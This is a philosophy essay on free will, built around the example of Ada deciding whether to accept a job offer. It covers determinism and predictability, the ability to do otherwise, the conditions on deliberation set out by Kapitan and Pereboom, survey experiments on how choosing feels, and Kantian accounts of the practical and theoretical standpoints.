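# Free choice as described by the agent, the observer and the modeller

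## What are the three ways of describing one choice?

Philosophers have traditionally understood free will as a person's power to control what she chooses and does. When she exercises it, her choices are "up to her". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will gives two common readings of that phrase: she is able to choose otherwise, or she is the source of what she does. Philosophers have long found this power hard to reconcile with their other beliefs. In the early modern period, some worried that it conflicted with a God who must create the best possible world, some with the principle that everything has a sufficient reason, and some with physical laws that seemed to govern every body, including human bodies.

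A single choice can be described in several ways, and the descriptions do not obviously fit together. Suppose Ada has been offered a job in another city and has until six o'clock to accept or decline. At four she is still weighing it. The salary is better, her sister lives near her present flat, and she has heard mixed things about the manager. In the agent's description, which is the choice as Ada sees it, she has two options, and what happens at six depends on what she decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) traces the common picture of control as selection among alternatives to people's "perspectives as practical deliberators". The usual image for this picture is a garden of forking paths, with one past behind Ada and more than one future ahead.

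The observer's description comes from a friend who has known Ada for fifteen years and has watched her take nearly every chance to move. He puts the probability that she will accept at 90%. Philosophers call a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, a credence, so his credence that she will accept is 0.9. He also considers the salary, but as evidence of what Ada will do, not to decide whether it is worth leaving a sister for.

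An economist who has never met Ada studies why people move for work. In his model, her decision is a variable with two values, accept and decline. Its causes include salary, age and distance from family, and its effects include where she lives next year and whether the firm advertises the post again. The modeller's description can take several forms. He can let the variable's causes fix the probability of each value. He can set it to "accept" from outside the model and work out what follows, which modellers call an intervention. Or he can drop individual decisions and track only the flow of workers between cities, in which case his model contains no choice.

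### Determinism and predictability

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world up to a time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. The state of only part of the world may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Mary, who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright blue star catches her eye. A month earlier, the light that reached her had not yet entered the solar system, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that date would have left open whether she stayed out. Likewise, if anything determines Ada's answer, it is the complete state of the world, and her reasons are a very small part of that state.

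Christian List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, states the thesis formally. A history *h* assigns a state of the world to every moment, and *h*ₜ is the part of that history up to time *t*. Now take all the histories that the laws permit. Determinism holds if, for any two of them, *h* and *h*′, and any time *t*,

*h*ₜ = *h*′ₜ implies *h* = *h*′.

Under determinism, two permitted histories that agree up to four o'clock today agree forever. Indeterminism means this is false, so at least two permitted histories share a past and then diverge.

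An event is predictable for a given observer if he can forecast it reliably with the information and computing power he has. The definition of determinism above doesn't refer to an observer, but the two ideas are easy to confuse. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated determinism in 1820 with an intelligence that knows every force and every position in nature, so that nothing is uncertain to it. Karl Popper went further in 1982 and defined determinism in terms of predictability. But later mathematical work showed that no finite intelligence, and no intelligence that is itself part of the world, could carry out Laplace's calculation for a world like ours.

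Much smaller systems can also be unpredictable in practice. On a frictionless billiard table with a convex obstacle, Newton's laws fix the ball's whole path from its starting position and direction, so the system is deterministic. But each bounce off the obstacle widens the gap between paths that began almost together, and after several bounces a tiny error in measuring the start makes the forecast useless. Ada's decision may likewise be fully determined, yet impossible for any friend or economist to predict, if it depends on which of two memories comes to her first at half past five.

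Events can also be predictable without being determined. On interpretations of quantum mechanics that treat radioactive decay as a matter of chance, even the complete state of a radium atom doesn't settle when it will decay, yet physicists predict half-lives to many decimal places. Similarly, if a random process in Ada's brain had a one in a thousand chance of making her decline, and everything else favoured acceptance, determinism would be false, but a friend who predicted acceptance would be right 999 times in 1,000. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that, for predictors like us, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

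So the friend's 90% doesn't settle whether determinism is true. Philosophers disagree about what the missing 10% represents. For John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, it could only be ignorance, because anyone who knew Ada thoroughly, and knew every inducement acting on her, could predict her conduct as surely as any physical event. List sees no sign of a psychology that could make such predictions. Genes, upbringing and education usually explain only part of the variation in how people behave, and researchers have shown at most that such variables change the probabilities. The evidence supports List on this point, since nobody has ever had the knowledge Mill described.

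Mill also observed that people do not feel less free because those who know them well are sure how they will choose. They sometimes resent being doubted, for example when an old friend is unsure whether they would take a bribe. List makes the related point that a choice can be likely without the alternative being impossible.

Fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does, is different from both determinism and predictability. If Ada were fated to take the job, she could send a refusal and still find herself at the new desk on Monday. In a deterministic world, a refusal would have its normal effect, and her thinking between four and six is one of the causes of whatever answer she sends. Mill suspected that most of his fellow determinists were fatalists "more or less, in their feelings", and he blamed the word "necessity", which people also use for things that no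 effort can prevent.

### The ability to do otherwise

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. A person can hold either view without an opinion on whether determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism reduces the best-known incompatibilist argument to two premises. The first is that someone who acts of her own free will could have done otherwise. The second is that if determinism is true, no one can do otherwise than she actually does. It follows that if determinism is true, no one acts of her own free will. The consequence argument defends the second premise more carefully, starting from the claim that no one has power over the past or the laws of nature. A separate incompatibilist argument is that people whose acts result from the distant past are not the ultimate sources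 of those acts, whether or not they could have done otherwise.

Some compatibilists reject the first premise and say that freedom doesn't require alternatives. Others accept it but reject the second, so they must explain the ability to do otherwise. Suppose Ada accepts at ten to six. List distinguishes three accounts of what would make it true that she could have declined. On a conditional reading, she would have declined if she had tried or chosen to. On a dispositional reading, she has a disposition to decline when she tries to in suitable circumstances. On a modal reading, it was possible for her to decline, with no "if" attached.

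Determinism does not threaten the conditional and dispositional readings, but critics think both set too low a standard for being able to do otherwise. In a standard counterexample, Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy or a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted it, so the conditional reading implies that she was able to pick it up, which is plainly wrong. Against the dispositional reading, List cites a pianist who can generally play a Beethoven sonata without a slip but freezes at an audition. She still has the disposition to play it, even though she can't play it in that room. List therefore adopts the modal reading, although it is the hardest one for a compatibilist to defend. It also seems closest to Ada's own thought at four o'clock, which is that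 she can still say no as things are, not just that she would if her wants were different.

### Three ways to conflict

In the plainest sense, two descriptions conflict when they cannot both be true. "Ada can decline" is compatible with "Ada will probably accept", and even with "Ada will accept". The latter contradicts "Ada will decline", but Ada has not said that. A friend who is sure she will accept would contradict her only if he claimed that she cannot decline, in the same sense of "can" that she has in mind. A determinist who says that only one future is possible may be making that claim, or may be using "possible" in a different sense from hers.

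Two descriptions can also be true together even though a particular person cannot believe both at once. The friend can easily believe that Ada will accept and that she has not made up her mind. If Ada says "I will accept, and I have not yet made up my mind", she reports the same facts, and what she says may well be true, but it sounds wrong coming from her. If there is an obstacle to her believing both, it arises because she is the one who has to decide. Philosophers disagree about whether the obstacle is real and, if it is, whether it amounts to more than pointlessness.

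The descriptions can also conflict in practice. Suppose a study finds that people who accept job offers sleep worse a year later, but only because restless people change jobs more often and also sleep badly. Changing jobs itself has no effect on sleep. An observer who treats Ada's acceptance as evidence should expect her to sleep worse if she accepts than if she declines. The economist who sets her decision to "accept" by intervention removes the influence of its usual causes, including restlessness, and finds no difference in her sleep. Both calculations may be correct, but if Ada cares about her sleep, the first gives her a reason to decline the job and the second does not. Even if the two descriptions were proved consistent, she would still have to decide which to use.

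### Three sources of relativity

When descriptions differ without contradicting each other, something about the describers has to explain the difference. One obvious possibility is that they know different things. An option is epistemically open to a person if nothing she is certain of rules it out. Declining is open in this sense to Ada, and also to her friend, who is only 90% sure. If a difference comes from knowledge alone, sharing information should remove it. Mill's treatment of doubt relies on differences in knowledge, as do theories on which a deliberator needs only that her options be epistemically open.

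If the friend tells Ada everything he knows, she may accept his evidence and even his figure, but she still owes the firm an answer by six, and she cannot decide by waiting to see what she does. Their positions still differ after they pool what they know, because she is deciding and he is predicting. Kantian accounts, on which the agent and the scientist occupy two standpoints on the same act, rest on this difference between deciding and predicting. So do arguments that people cannot, or should not, have option-credences, which are credences about which option they themselves will choose. Interventions arguably involve the same difference, because a modeller who sets a variable by hand treats it much as a person treats a choice that is hers to make.

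The level of detail is also separate from the describer's knowledge and job. If someone notes every thirty seconds which quarter of the billiard table the ball is in, the list will look random. If she divides the table into two-centimetre squares and notes the ball's square every tenth of a second, the list will be far from random. She could compile both lists from the same film, with the same knowledge and the same job.

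List's compatibilism depends on the level of detail at which an agent is described. A theory of agents describes Ada's beliefs, desires and surroundings. Many different physical states of the world fit that description, and some may lead her to accept and others to decline. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance also involves a choice of level, but it is tied to prediction too, since taking the stance means predicting a system by treating it as acting rationally on beliefs and desires.

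List expects critics to reply that this is only ignorance under another name, and that he has used the limits of the human sciences to define free will into existence. He answers that beliefs and desires are also absent from physics, yet few people doubt them for that reason. Decision theorists also need sets of options, because adding an option can change what they predict someone will do even when she does not take it. The answer deals with the charge of ignorance fairly well, because which physical states fit a given description of Ada does not depend on what anybody knows. An incompatibilist can accept all of this and still ask why her freedom should depend on what the coarser description leaves open when the finer one leaves nothing open.

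## Must a person who deliberates believe that several options are open?

At four o'clock, Ada seems to assume that she can accept the job and that she can decline it. Two incompatibilist philosophers, Richard Taylor and Peter van Inwagen, argued that she must assume this. Taylor held that nobody can deliberate about what to do without believing that it is up to them. In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), van Inwagen wrote that someone who deliberates between two acts shows by her behaviour that she believes she can do either one.

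If they are right, a determinist faces a contradiction whenever she makes a decision. Van Inwagen concluded that anyone who rejects free will condemns herself to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency", because she contradicts her own theory whenever she deliberates. This would not prove determinism false, since everyone who deliberates might be mistaken in believing that several options are open. Hector-Neri Castañeda, who also thought that practical thinking presupposes freedom, allowed for that possibility but said it would make the universe "ugly".

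The contradiction takes some care to find. As Kapitan (1986) points out in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, a determinist believes that something already determines whatever she will do. But she doesn't know whether she will accept or decline, so she need not believe of either one that something already determines it. Nor does a deliberator contradict determinism merely by having no belief yet that anything determines her to accept, since that is different from believing that nothing does.

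Taylor's side needs a stronger premise to get a contradiction. When Ada treats an option as open, she must believe that nothing in the past or present settles whether she will take it. She also believes that she will take one of her two options, so she is committed to at least one undetermined act, and determinism allows none. Kapitan calls this reading of openness the Standard Interpretation, and philosophers have often read Kant's claim that we act under the idea of freedom this way. List, who thinks that people can do otherwise even if determinism is true, could accept the weaker claim that Ada believes she can do either thing and find no contradiction. Kapitan replies that Ada needs a belief about her evidence and the effect of her choice, not about the whole state of the world.

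### The two doors

In the simplest version of that reply, Ada's options only have to be open as far as she knows. An example from van Inwagen challenges this version. A man is in a room with two doors. He believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. Van Inwagen asks us to try to imagine him deliberating about which door to leave by. In *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, Caruso (2020) quotes Dana Nelkin, who thinks the man can deliberate about which door to try, or which handle to jiggle, but not about which door to open.

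The man's beliefs are consistent with his leaving by the left door and with his leaving by the right. If ignorance were enough for deliberation, he should have no difficulty deliberating. A determinist seems always to be in his position, since she believes that only one option is open to her and doesn't know which. Anyone who thinks that she can deliberate consistently has to find a difference between her and the man in the room.

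### Kapitan's conditions

Kapitan finds the difference in what each of them believes about the effect of choosing. On his account, an agent presumes that doing *A* is open to her if and only if both of these hold:

1. She presumes that she would do *A* if and only if she chose to do *A*.
2. She presumes that, if *S* is any set of her beliefs, her doing *A* is contingent relative to *S*.

An act is contingent relative to *S* when *S* implies neither that the agent does it nor that she doesn't. Several acts form a range of open alternatives for her if she presumes that each is open and that she cannot do them all. She may presume something by taking it for granted, even if she can't put it into words.

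The man in the room fails the first condition, because he doesn't think that he would leave by the left door if he chose to. The second condition is needed because the first is not sufficient. Kapitan imagines Nadia in an ice cream shop. She would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to, but she dislikes the taste, knows that it gives her a rash, and has concluded that these facts will cause her not to choose it, so she no longer treats it as an option.

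The second condition concerns what the agent thinks she believes, which may differ from all that she does believe. Mr Hawkins decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three. By two he has forgotten this, and he starts wondering whether to play golf at three. His beliefs, taken together, rule out golf, but he is plainly deliberating about it.

Kapitan then returns to Nadia, who still has 32 flavours to choose from. The local astrologer has told her that it is already determined that she won't choose one of them, but not which one, and she believes him. On the Standard Interpretation she can no longer deliberate, since she doesn't believe that every flavour is undetermined. Kapitan thinks that she can still deliberate, and that doing so has a point, because she will get whatever she chooses and will choose well only if she thinks about it. He admits that others may have a different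 intuition. His verdict is more plausible, because it would be strange for Nadia to go without ice cream over a prediction that gives her no reason to prefer one flavour to another and doesn't prevent her from getting the one she chooses.

### Pereboom's conditions

Derk Pereboom developed a similar account in *A Compatibilist Account of the Epistemic Conditions on Rational Deliberation* (2008). Caruso defends it in the wording that Pereboom gave it in 2014, which sets two requirements on rational deliberation:

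- **Openness.** For each of the distinct actions she is considering, the agent is certain neither that she will do it nor that she won't. Also, her doing it is consistent with every proposition that is settled for her in the context, or, if it is not, she doesn't believe that it is inconsistent.
- **Efficacy.** For each of two actions, the agent believes that if her deliberation led her to judge that action best, then under normal conditions she would do it on the basis of that deliberation.

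A proposition is settled for someone if she believes it and disregards any doubt she has about it. The last part of the openness requirement deals with people like Mr Hawkins, who overlook a conflict among their beliefs.

The two accounts differ slightly. Kapitan's first condition links the act to a choice, while Pereboom's efficacy requirement links it to a judgement about what is best. Kapitan's second condition implies that a rational deliberator takes herself to have no belief yet about which option she will choose. Pereboom excludes only certainty, so on his account Ada could still deliberate while thinking it likely that she will accept. Whether she can have such a credence about her own act is a separate dispute.

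Suppose Ada is a determinist. She believes that something already fixes her answer, but she cannot work out which answer it is. So she is certain of neither answer, and neither conflicts with anything she regards as settled. She also believes that she would send a refusal if she came to judge declining best, and an acceptance if she came to judge accepting best. She can believe all this and still be a determinist, because determinism, unlike fatalism, allows her deliberation to be among the causes of her answer. She therefore meets both of Pereboom's requirements and, for the same reasons, Kapitan's two conditions.

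Caruso also offers a quicker argument. He reports that he deliberated one morning about what to wear while believing in determinism, and that he is more certain of this than of any philosophical argument against it. His example shows that determinists deliberate, but van Inwagen never denied that. Van Inwagen claimed that determinists have inconsistent beliefs when they deliberate, and people often have inconsistent beliefs without noticing. The detailed conditions answer van Inwagen better than the anecdote does.

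### Objections to the weaker conditions

*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom has not explained why deliberation would be irrational in some cases and yet appropriate for a determinist. A critic might use the two doors to press the point. If determinism is true and Ada is going to accept, then the past and the laws rule out her judging it best to decline, just as the lock rules out leaving by one of the doors. She knows that they rule out one of the two judgements. The critic could then ask why it should help her that she would refuse if she judged it best to decline.

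The answer depends on where the obstacle is. The lock comes between the man's judgement and his leaving, so he may reach a good conclusion and still be unable to act on it. Whatever rules out one of Ada's answers does so through her thinking, and she will give whichever answer she judges best. If people deliberate in order to act on their best judgement, this is a good reason to treat the cases differently. It will not satisfy someone who thinks people deliberate to select among futures that are all physically possible.

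Yishai Cohen (2018) tried to construct a case in which someone meets Pereboom's conditions and still cannot rationally deliberate. Betty has two buttons. The left one pays her $1,000, which she would like to put towards her debts, and the right one pays the same sum to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide which button she will press, and that while she deliberates they will make her slightly more or less selfish, so that she decides accordingly. She doesn't know which way the coin fell.

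Cohen argues that Betty cannot rationally deliberate by comparing her with Alex, who is watching a billiards match live on television. The next player will strike the cue ball to the left or right, and each shot will pocket a different ball. Alex obviously can't deliberate about which ball to let into the pocket, since he has no influence over the shot. Betty has no influence over the neuroscientists either, and what they do is sufficient for what she presses. Cohen then changes the story in steps. First the neuroscientists programme Betty at birth, then her community's training replaces them, and finally there is only ordinary determinism. He sees nothing in any of these changes that would restore her ability to deliberate.

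Caruso replies that Betty helps to cause what happens next, because whatever the neuroscientists do takes effect through her decision, whereas Alex plays no part in causing the billiard shot. Cohen had anticipated an exception for events that are the agent's own decisions, and called it *ad hoc*. The exception seems natural, though, since the purpose of deliberation is to bring about one's own decisions.

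Cohen's case also has the weakness that Betty may not meet the efficacy requirement, although Caruso grants that she meets both conditions. Cohen says that the manipulation doesn't alter her final judgement about what she has most reason to do. She could therefore judge it best to give the money to Oxfam and still find herself pressing the left button. If she knows this, it is doubtful that she believes her judgement would be effective. Cohen could reply that the requirement doesn't apply because manipulation is not a "normal condition". But the same reply could be made about the locked door, and then the requirement would no longer explain why the man in the room can't deliberate.

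Meeting these conditions doesn't make anyone free. Caruso thinks determinism is incompatible with the free will people would need to deserve blame. He argues only that a person can deliberate while believing in determinism without contradiction.

### Experiments on the experience of choosing

Kapitan's and Pereboom's conditions state what a deliberator needs to believe, but people might believe or feel more than that. Some philosophers have described their own experience, and their reports differ. C. A. Campbell could not help believing that it lay with him "quite absolutely" which of two genuinely open possibilities he adopted. Mill found no such belief in himself. When he imagined having acted differently, he always imagined knowing something different or wanting something more or less strongly.

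Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, thought that philosophers' theories might be influencing these reports, so they surveyed 96 undergraduates who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined or remembered a tough decision after which they thought "I could have chosen otherwise", and picked the statement that best described what they meant. Sixty-two percent said that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Another 35% said that they could have even if everything at the moment of choice had been exactly the same, and 3% chose neither.

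In a second survey, 33 people imagined missing a short putt and thinking "I could have made that putt". Only 24% took this to mean they could have made it under exactly the same conditions, while 43% took it to mean they could have made it only if something had been different. The team also asked 12 people to think aloud while choosing among three apartments. They mostly just mentioned features they liked and disliked.

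The team describes an older experiment that shows how easily training can affect such reports. In 1927 the psychologist Honoria Wells published a study of six trained observers, including herself, who chose between pairs of liquids over hundreds of trials and described what went through their minds. At first their reports were rather passive, and one said that a liquid "seemed to draw me". They also said that something in the choice was escaping them. They were told to watch for it, and soon reported experiences of "self-activity", a term they knew from the theories they had studied. They may have learned to notice something real or just learned what to say.

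In *Phenomenal Abilities*, Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013) criticised the student survey for telling people to think that they could have chosen otherwise, without checking that they had felt this when they chose. They also objected that it relied on memory and used difficult decisions, in which "I could have done otherwise" may express how committed someone is to her choice. Their own three studies recruited 84, 155 and 106 people online. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it felt as if they could choose either option. Those who agreed then read about determinism under the neutral name "causal completeness" and answered questions that checked their understanding. Those who passed rated a final statement. In most conditions, this was either that the feeling was mistaken if causal completeness is true, or that they couldn't really have chosen differently if it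 is true.

| Situation | People who rated the final statement | Mean agreement (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined steering a sled left or right | 27 | 4.93 |
| Imagined having steered it years ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Imagined giving to one of two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| Really chose between the two tree charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| Really chose between a tree charity and a children's cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
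| Really chose between two buttons, one of which paid a bonus | 41 | 5.34 |
| Same buttons, but asked about not knowing which paid the bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

In the first six rows, a mean above 4 indicates that participants thought determinism conflicted with their experience or with their claim that they could have done otherwise. All six means are significantly above 4. The last row is a control, in which participants rated the statement that, if causal completeness is true, they had known all along which button paid the bonus. They rightly tended to reject it. Deery and colleagues concluded that people experience their options as open in a way that determinism rules out, and that this feeling is more than uncertainty.

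The result is open to several objections. The training taught participants that, under causal completeness, everything that led up to a decision "made it so that it had to happen". Anyone who had learned this would probably agree that she couldn't have chosen differently, however the decision had felt. The sled study avoids this problem by asking whether there was "something mistaken" about how the decision felt, but the researchers worried that people might misread that wording. The imagined present choice in that study also produced the lowest of the six means. The control is flawed because it concerns ignorance of where the bonus was, whereas Kapitan and Pereboom are concerned with ignorance of what one will choose. The studies also weaken one of the team's criticisms of the student survey, since people who judged a past choice were no less likely to see a conflict than people who imagined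 a present one.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) cites Carstensen and colleagues (2023) for the view that common sense pictures a free choice as a fork in the road, where the agent could do one thing or another. That picture fits both sides, because it doesn't specify whether both branches are physically possible or only possible as far as the agent knows. Deery and Nahmias, who had been on opposite sides of the earlier experiments, review the field in *The Experience of Free Agency* (2023) and describe the evidence as extremely limited and pointing both ways.

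Even if every participant had felt that her choice was undetermined, it wouldn't follow that deliberation requires this feeling. Deery and colleagues accept this. They think their results count against the claim that people's present beliefs about their deliberations are compatible with determinism. People might still be able to revise those beliefs, and we can at least conceive of a rational being who lacks them. Pereboom's conditions are about what rational deliberation requires, so they could be correct even if most people believe something stronger.

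### Could a feeling of openness show that determinism is false?

Some libertarians, who are incompatibilists and believe that people have free will, treat the feeling as evidence. Timothy O'Connor says it seems to him that he produces his decisions in view of his reasons and that he could have decided differently in an unconditional sense. He thinks we should take such experiences at face value, as we do with perception, unless we have strong grounds for doubt.

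One difficulty is determining what the experience contains. According to Deery and Nahmias, Terry Horgan holds that Ada can tell by introspection that her experience does not present her choice as determined by her earlier states. He argues that introspection cannot establish the further claim that her experience presents her choice as *not* determined by them. People who think it can may be mistakenly inferring the second claim from the first. Kapitan similarly holds that Ada's experience may justify her in saying that she is free to decline as far as she can tell, but not that she is free to decline given every past and present condition, even if that is true.

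Suppose, though, that her experience does present the choice as undetermined. It would then be evidence against determinism only if she were more likely to have it in an undetermined world, that is, only if

P(feeling | indeterminism) > P(feeling | determinism).

Deery's explanation of the feeling gives no reason to expect such a difference. To plan, people simulate what would happen if they took each of their options. They treat their own choice as a variable set from outside, much as the economist does when he intervenes on Ada's decision. The variable must be able to take several values, or they would have nothing to compare. When they then think of the same choice as the product of earlier causes, it can take only one value, and the two models seem to conflict. A completely deterministic brain could plan this way and would produce the same sense of openness.

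Deery has also suggested that the experience need not be an illusion even if determinism is true. He borrows an idea from David Chalmers's work on colour. An apple looks as if a simple red quality covers its surface, but physics probably rules out such a quality. People still see the apple's colour correctly, in an everyday sense, when it has whatever property normally causes things to look red. Likewise, Ada's sense that she can go either way might be accurate in an everyday sense if she has whatever capacities normally produce it. The experience would then not be evidence of indeterminism, since those capacities could exist in a deterministic world.

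O'Connor fears that if we distrust this experience, we will have to distrust perception too. But when Ada sees a cup, light from it affects her eyes, and she would normally have a different experience if the cup were not there. Her feeling of openness could be evidence in the same way only if choosing felt different when her choice lacked a sufficient cause. Deery and colleagues ran the experiments that best support Campbell's and O'Connor's descriptions of the experience, but they also decline to treat it as evidence that choices are undetermined.

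## Can the agent's standpoint and the scientist's both be right?

If Ada's sense that she can go either way is no evidence against determinism, earlier causes may fix her answer. A scientist who knew those causes could explain the answer she is still trying to reach. Immanuel Kant thought both could be right. In the third section of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he claimed that a rational being "cannot act otherwise than under the idea of freedom". He also held that every human action, viewed as an event in nature, has earlier causes that determine it.

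Korsgaard (2024) explains in *How We Can Be Free* that Kant's first claim rests on the idea that a rational will cannot regard an "alien cause", meaning anything outside itself, as determining what it decides. If Ada came to think that a drug was making her want to accept, she would stop treating that wish as her own conclusion and go back to thinking about the salary and her sister. Kant infers that anyone who has to act under the idea of freedom is free "in a practical respect", which means that any law that would bind a free being also binds them. He doesn't infer that a scientist could discover their freedom by studying them.

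Kant could have reconciled his two claims by accepting a weaker kind of freedom. David Hume, for example, thought an action could be free if it had the right sort of causes inside the agent. Pereboom (2025), in *Kant on Free Will*, quotes Kant's reply that this is a "wretched subterfuge". Kant thought it would give people only the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up. He wanted transcendental freedom, the power to begin a series of events without being determined to do so by any earlier cause. He was therefore an incompatibilist about freedom who also believed that determinism holds throughout nature.

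Kant's solution relies on distinguishing appearances, or things as we experience them in space and time, from things in themselves, or things as they are apart from our experience. Ada is subject to causes as she appears but may be free as she is in herself. Kant claimed only that this involves no contradiction, and Pereboom stresses how little that establishes. The idea that water is an element involves no contradiction either, but water could not have been one. Kant also wrote in the *Groundwork* that we will never comprehend how freedom is possible. Aylsworth (2018), in *Cracks in the Keystone*, takes this to mean that we cannot know, even in principle, how the two sides of a person are related.

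### Two worlds, or one world considered in two ways

On the two-world reading of Kant, appearances and things in themselves are different things. There is a phenomenal Ada, who lives in space and time and whose answer has determining causes, and a noumenal Ada, who is outside space and time and chooses freely. This removes the contradiction, because the two claims are about different subjects. But Kant insisted, with good reason, that "one and the same" being is both free and subject to natural causes. Beizaei (2024) argues in *Transcendental idealism and Kant's reconciliation of determinism and libertarianism* that Kant wanted to save freedom in order to save moral responsibility. If only the noumenal Ada is free, it is hard to see why anyone should blame the phenomenal Ada, who merely carries out the other's choice.

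Some defenders reply that a single human being has a phenomenal part and a noumenal part. Beizaei answers that a whole doesn't have a property just because one of its parts has it. Ada herself would then be neither free nor subject to causes.

Pereboom raises a different problem for the two-world reading. On this reading, physical causes determine that Ada will accept, and the noumenal Ada freely chooses to accept. One such match would not be surprising, but the reading requires a match for every free choice anyone makes. If those choices were independent of physical causes, we would expect some of them to break the laws of nature. A theist could adapt an idea from the theologian Luis de Molina and say that God created only those free beings whose choices would fit the laws he intended. Critics of Molina doubt that there are facts about what a free being would choose in situations that never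 arise. So the two-world reading is consistent, but it requires either a vast coincidence or a disputed theological claim.

Other interpreters think there is one Ada with two kinds of property: she is free intrinsically, and she is subject to causes in her relations to other things. Beizaei objects that reclassifying properties removes a contradiction only when people had confused two properties in the first place. If you say that reading Kant is valuable in itself and I say that it has no further benefits, we don't disagree, because we are talking about different kinds of value. But for Kant, being free rules out being subject to determining causes, so if Ada is one person, she can't have both properties, however we classify them.

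On the remaining reading, the distinction concerns only how we consider Ada. We explain and predict her act from the theoretical standpoint, and she decides what to do from the practical standpoint. Henry Allison, Lewis White Beck and Christine Korsgaard have all read Kant this way. This reading needs much less metaphysics than the other two, but its defenders have to explain what it means to be free "from a standpoint".

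### Korsgaard on deciding as if free

Korsgaard asks you to imagine that you are taking part in a scientific study and know that a device in your brain will determine everything you do today. The device works through your thoughts rather than by moving your limbs directly. You decide to spend the morning working, then realise that the device must have caused that decision. You rebel and decide to go shopping, then realise that it must have caused that too. Korsgaard concludes that trying to outguess the device can only stop you from deciding. To do anything at all, you have to ignore the device and make up your mind as if you were free.

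Cohen reached the opposite conclusion to Korsgaard's when considering Betty and her two buttons. Korsgaard's conclusion seems better, because the person with the device still has to decide how to spend her morning, and she can only do that sensibly by thinking about work and shopping.

However, a person can ignore a fact while still believing it. A surgeon may need to ignore the fact that her patient is a friend, but she still believes it during the operation. Likewise, the person with the device can believe all day that it determines her thoughts. If acting under the idea of freedom is only a way of proceeding, it cannot contradict determinism, because it involves no claim about causes. Proceeding this way is also close to what Pereboom's conditions on deliberation already allow.

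Korsgaard argues for a stronger conclusion. She grants that we have no theoretical knowledge that we are free. When we look inward, we find only one thought following another, and something other than our own reasoning might be producing the sequence. But we have to act, and "nothing counts as acting under the conception of ourselves as passive beings". We must therefore regard the principles of practical reason as binding on us, and so believe that we can act on them because they bind us. This is just how transcendentally free beings would act. She concludes that, from a practical point of view, we are transcendentally free and there is nothing more to prove.

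The word "believe" opens this argument to an objection that Beizaei credits to Dana Nelkin. Suppose Ada believes on practical grounds that she is free, in a sense that determinism rules out, and on theoretical grounds that she is not. Her reasons differ in kind, but the two beliefs still contradict each other.

Defenders of the two standpoints often reply that nobody can occupy both at once, but that doesn't help much, because people don't lose a belief when they turn to something else. If a shopkeeper believes that his business is solvent whenever he talks to the bank, and that it is insolvent whenever he does his accounts, his beliefs are inconsistent even if he never has both thoughts in the same afternoon. Nor is Nelkin telling people to stop feeling free. In her 2011 book, as quoted by The Information Philosopher, she says that we have an "unshakeable sense" of ourselves as free and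 responsible.

A better reply would be that Kantian belief is not ordinary belief. On Pereboom's interpretation, someone believes something in Kant's practical sense when she sets aside her doubts about it and lets it guide her. But he points out that she can't do this with something she is certain is false. If Ada is certain that determinism is true of her, and thinks that it rules out freedom, she can't believe in her freedom this way. Kant avoided this problem by allowing practical belief only where theory cannot settle the matter, which is why he would say that Ada is free *as she is in herself*, not simply that she is free. Without some version of that distinction, assigning the two claims to different standpoints does not make them consistent.

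### Does needing to assume freedom show that we have it?

Even if the belief were consistent, it might be false. A chess player may have to assume that her opponent hasn't seen a threat, because otherwise she has no move worth making, but the opponent may still have seen it. Pereboom makes a related point about Kant's argument from morality. Kant thought that if people ought to do something, they must be able to do it, so moral obligations would require transcendental freedom. But they would require people to be free, not to believe that they are. Kant's argument for belief in God is different, because he worried that people would lose heart if they didn't expect virtue to lead to happiness, and the belief itself could prevent that.

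Korsgaard can reply to this objection that she never offered a theoretical proof. She claims that doubts about whether we are really active can make no difference to what we do. That is plausible when Ada is deciding about the job, since she would have to weigh the same considerations with or without these doubts.

It is much less plausible when we decide what to do to other people. Kant imagined an island society that is about to disband and has a murderer in prison. Punishing him can do no good, but Kant thought the islanders must execute him before they leave, because he deserves it. Suppose the murderer protests that earlier causes determined his crime. Pereboom asks whether the islanders could decently answer that they have no evidence he was free, but that the idea is consistent and they need it to justify punishing him. He thinks that harming someone requires a much stronger justification,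 and he is surely right. The islanders have to treat their *own* next decision as theirs to make, but they can do that without supposing that the murderer was free when he killed.

### Bok on what counts as possible

Hilary Bok also separates the practical standpoint from the theoretical one, but she defines freedom in a way a determinist can accept. In *Freedom and Responsibility* (1998), she says that a person is free if she can determine her actions through practical reasoning, and that she is free to choose among all the acts she would perform if she chose to. Bezuidenhout (2000) explains this view in a review of the book. If determinism is true, only one of Ada's alternatives is possible without qualification. But when Ada asks what to do, the alternatives that matter are the ones her choice would bring about. She would accept if she chose to and decline if she chose to, so both are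 alternatives for her. Working in Paris from tomorrow is not, because nobody has offered her a job there.

Bok therefore removes the contradiction. "Ada has two alternatives" and "only one future is possible" involve different notions of possibility, so both can be true.

Bok holds that the practical standpoint also yields objective truths. Practical reasoning takes all its data from theoretical reasoning, so two situations that were the same in every theoretical respect could not differ in what Ada ought to do. In philosophers' terms, the practical facts supervene on the theoretical ones. But Ada still has to work out from those data whether the salary is worth the move, and no list of causes can replace that reasoning. Bezuidenhout complains that Bok never explains what sort of supervenience she means, or what the practical facts are if practical reasoning supplies no data of its own.

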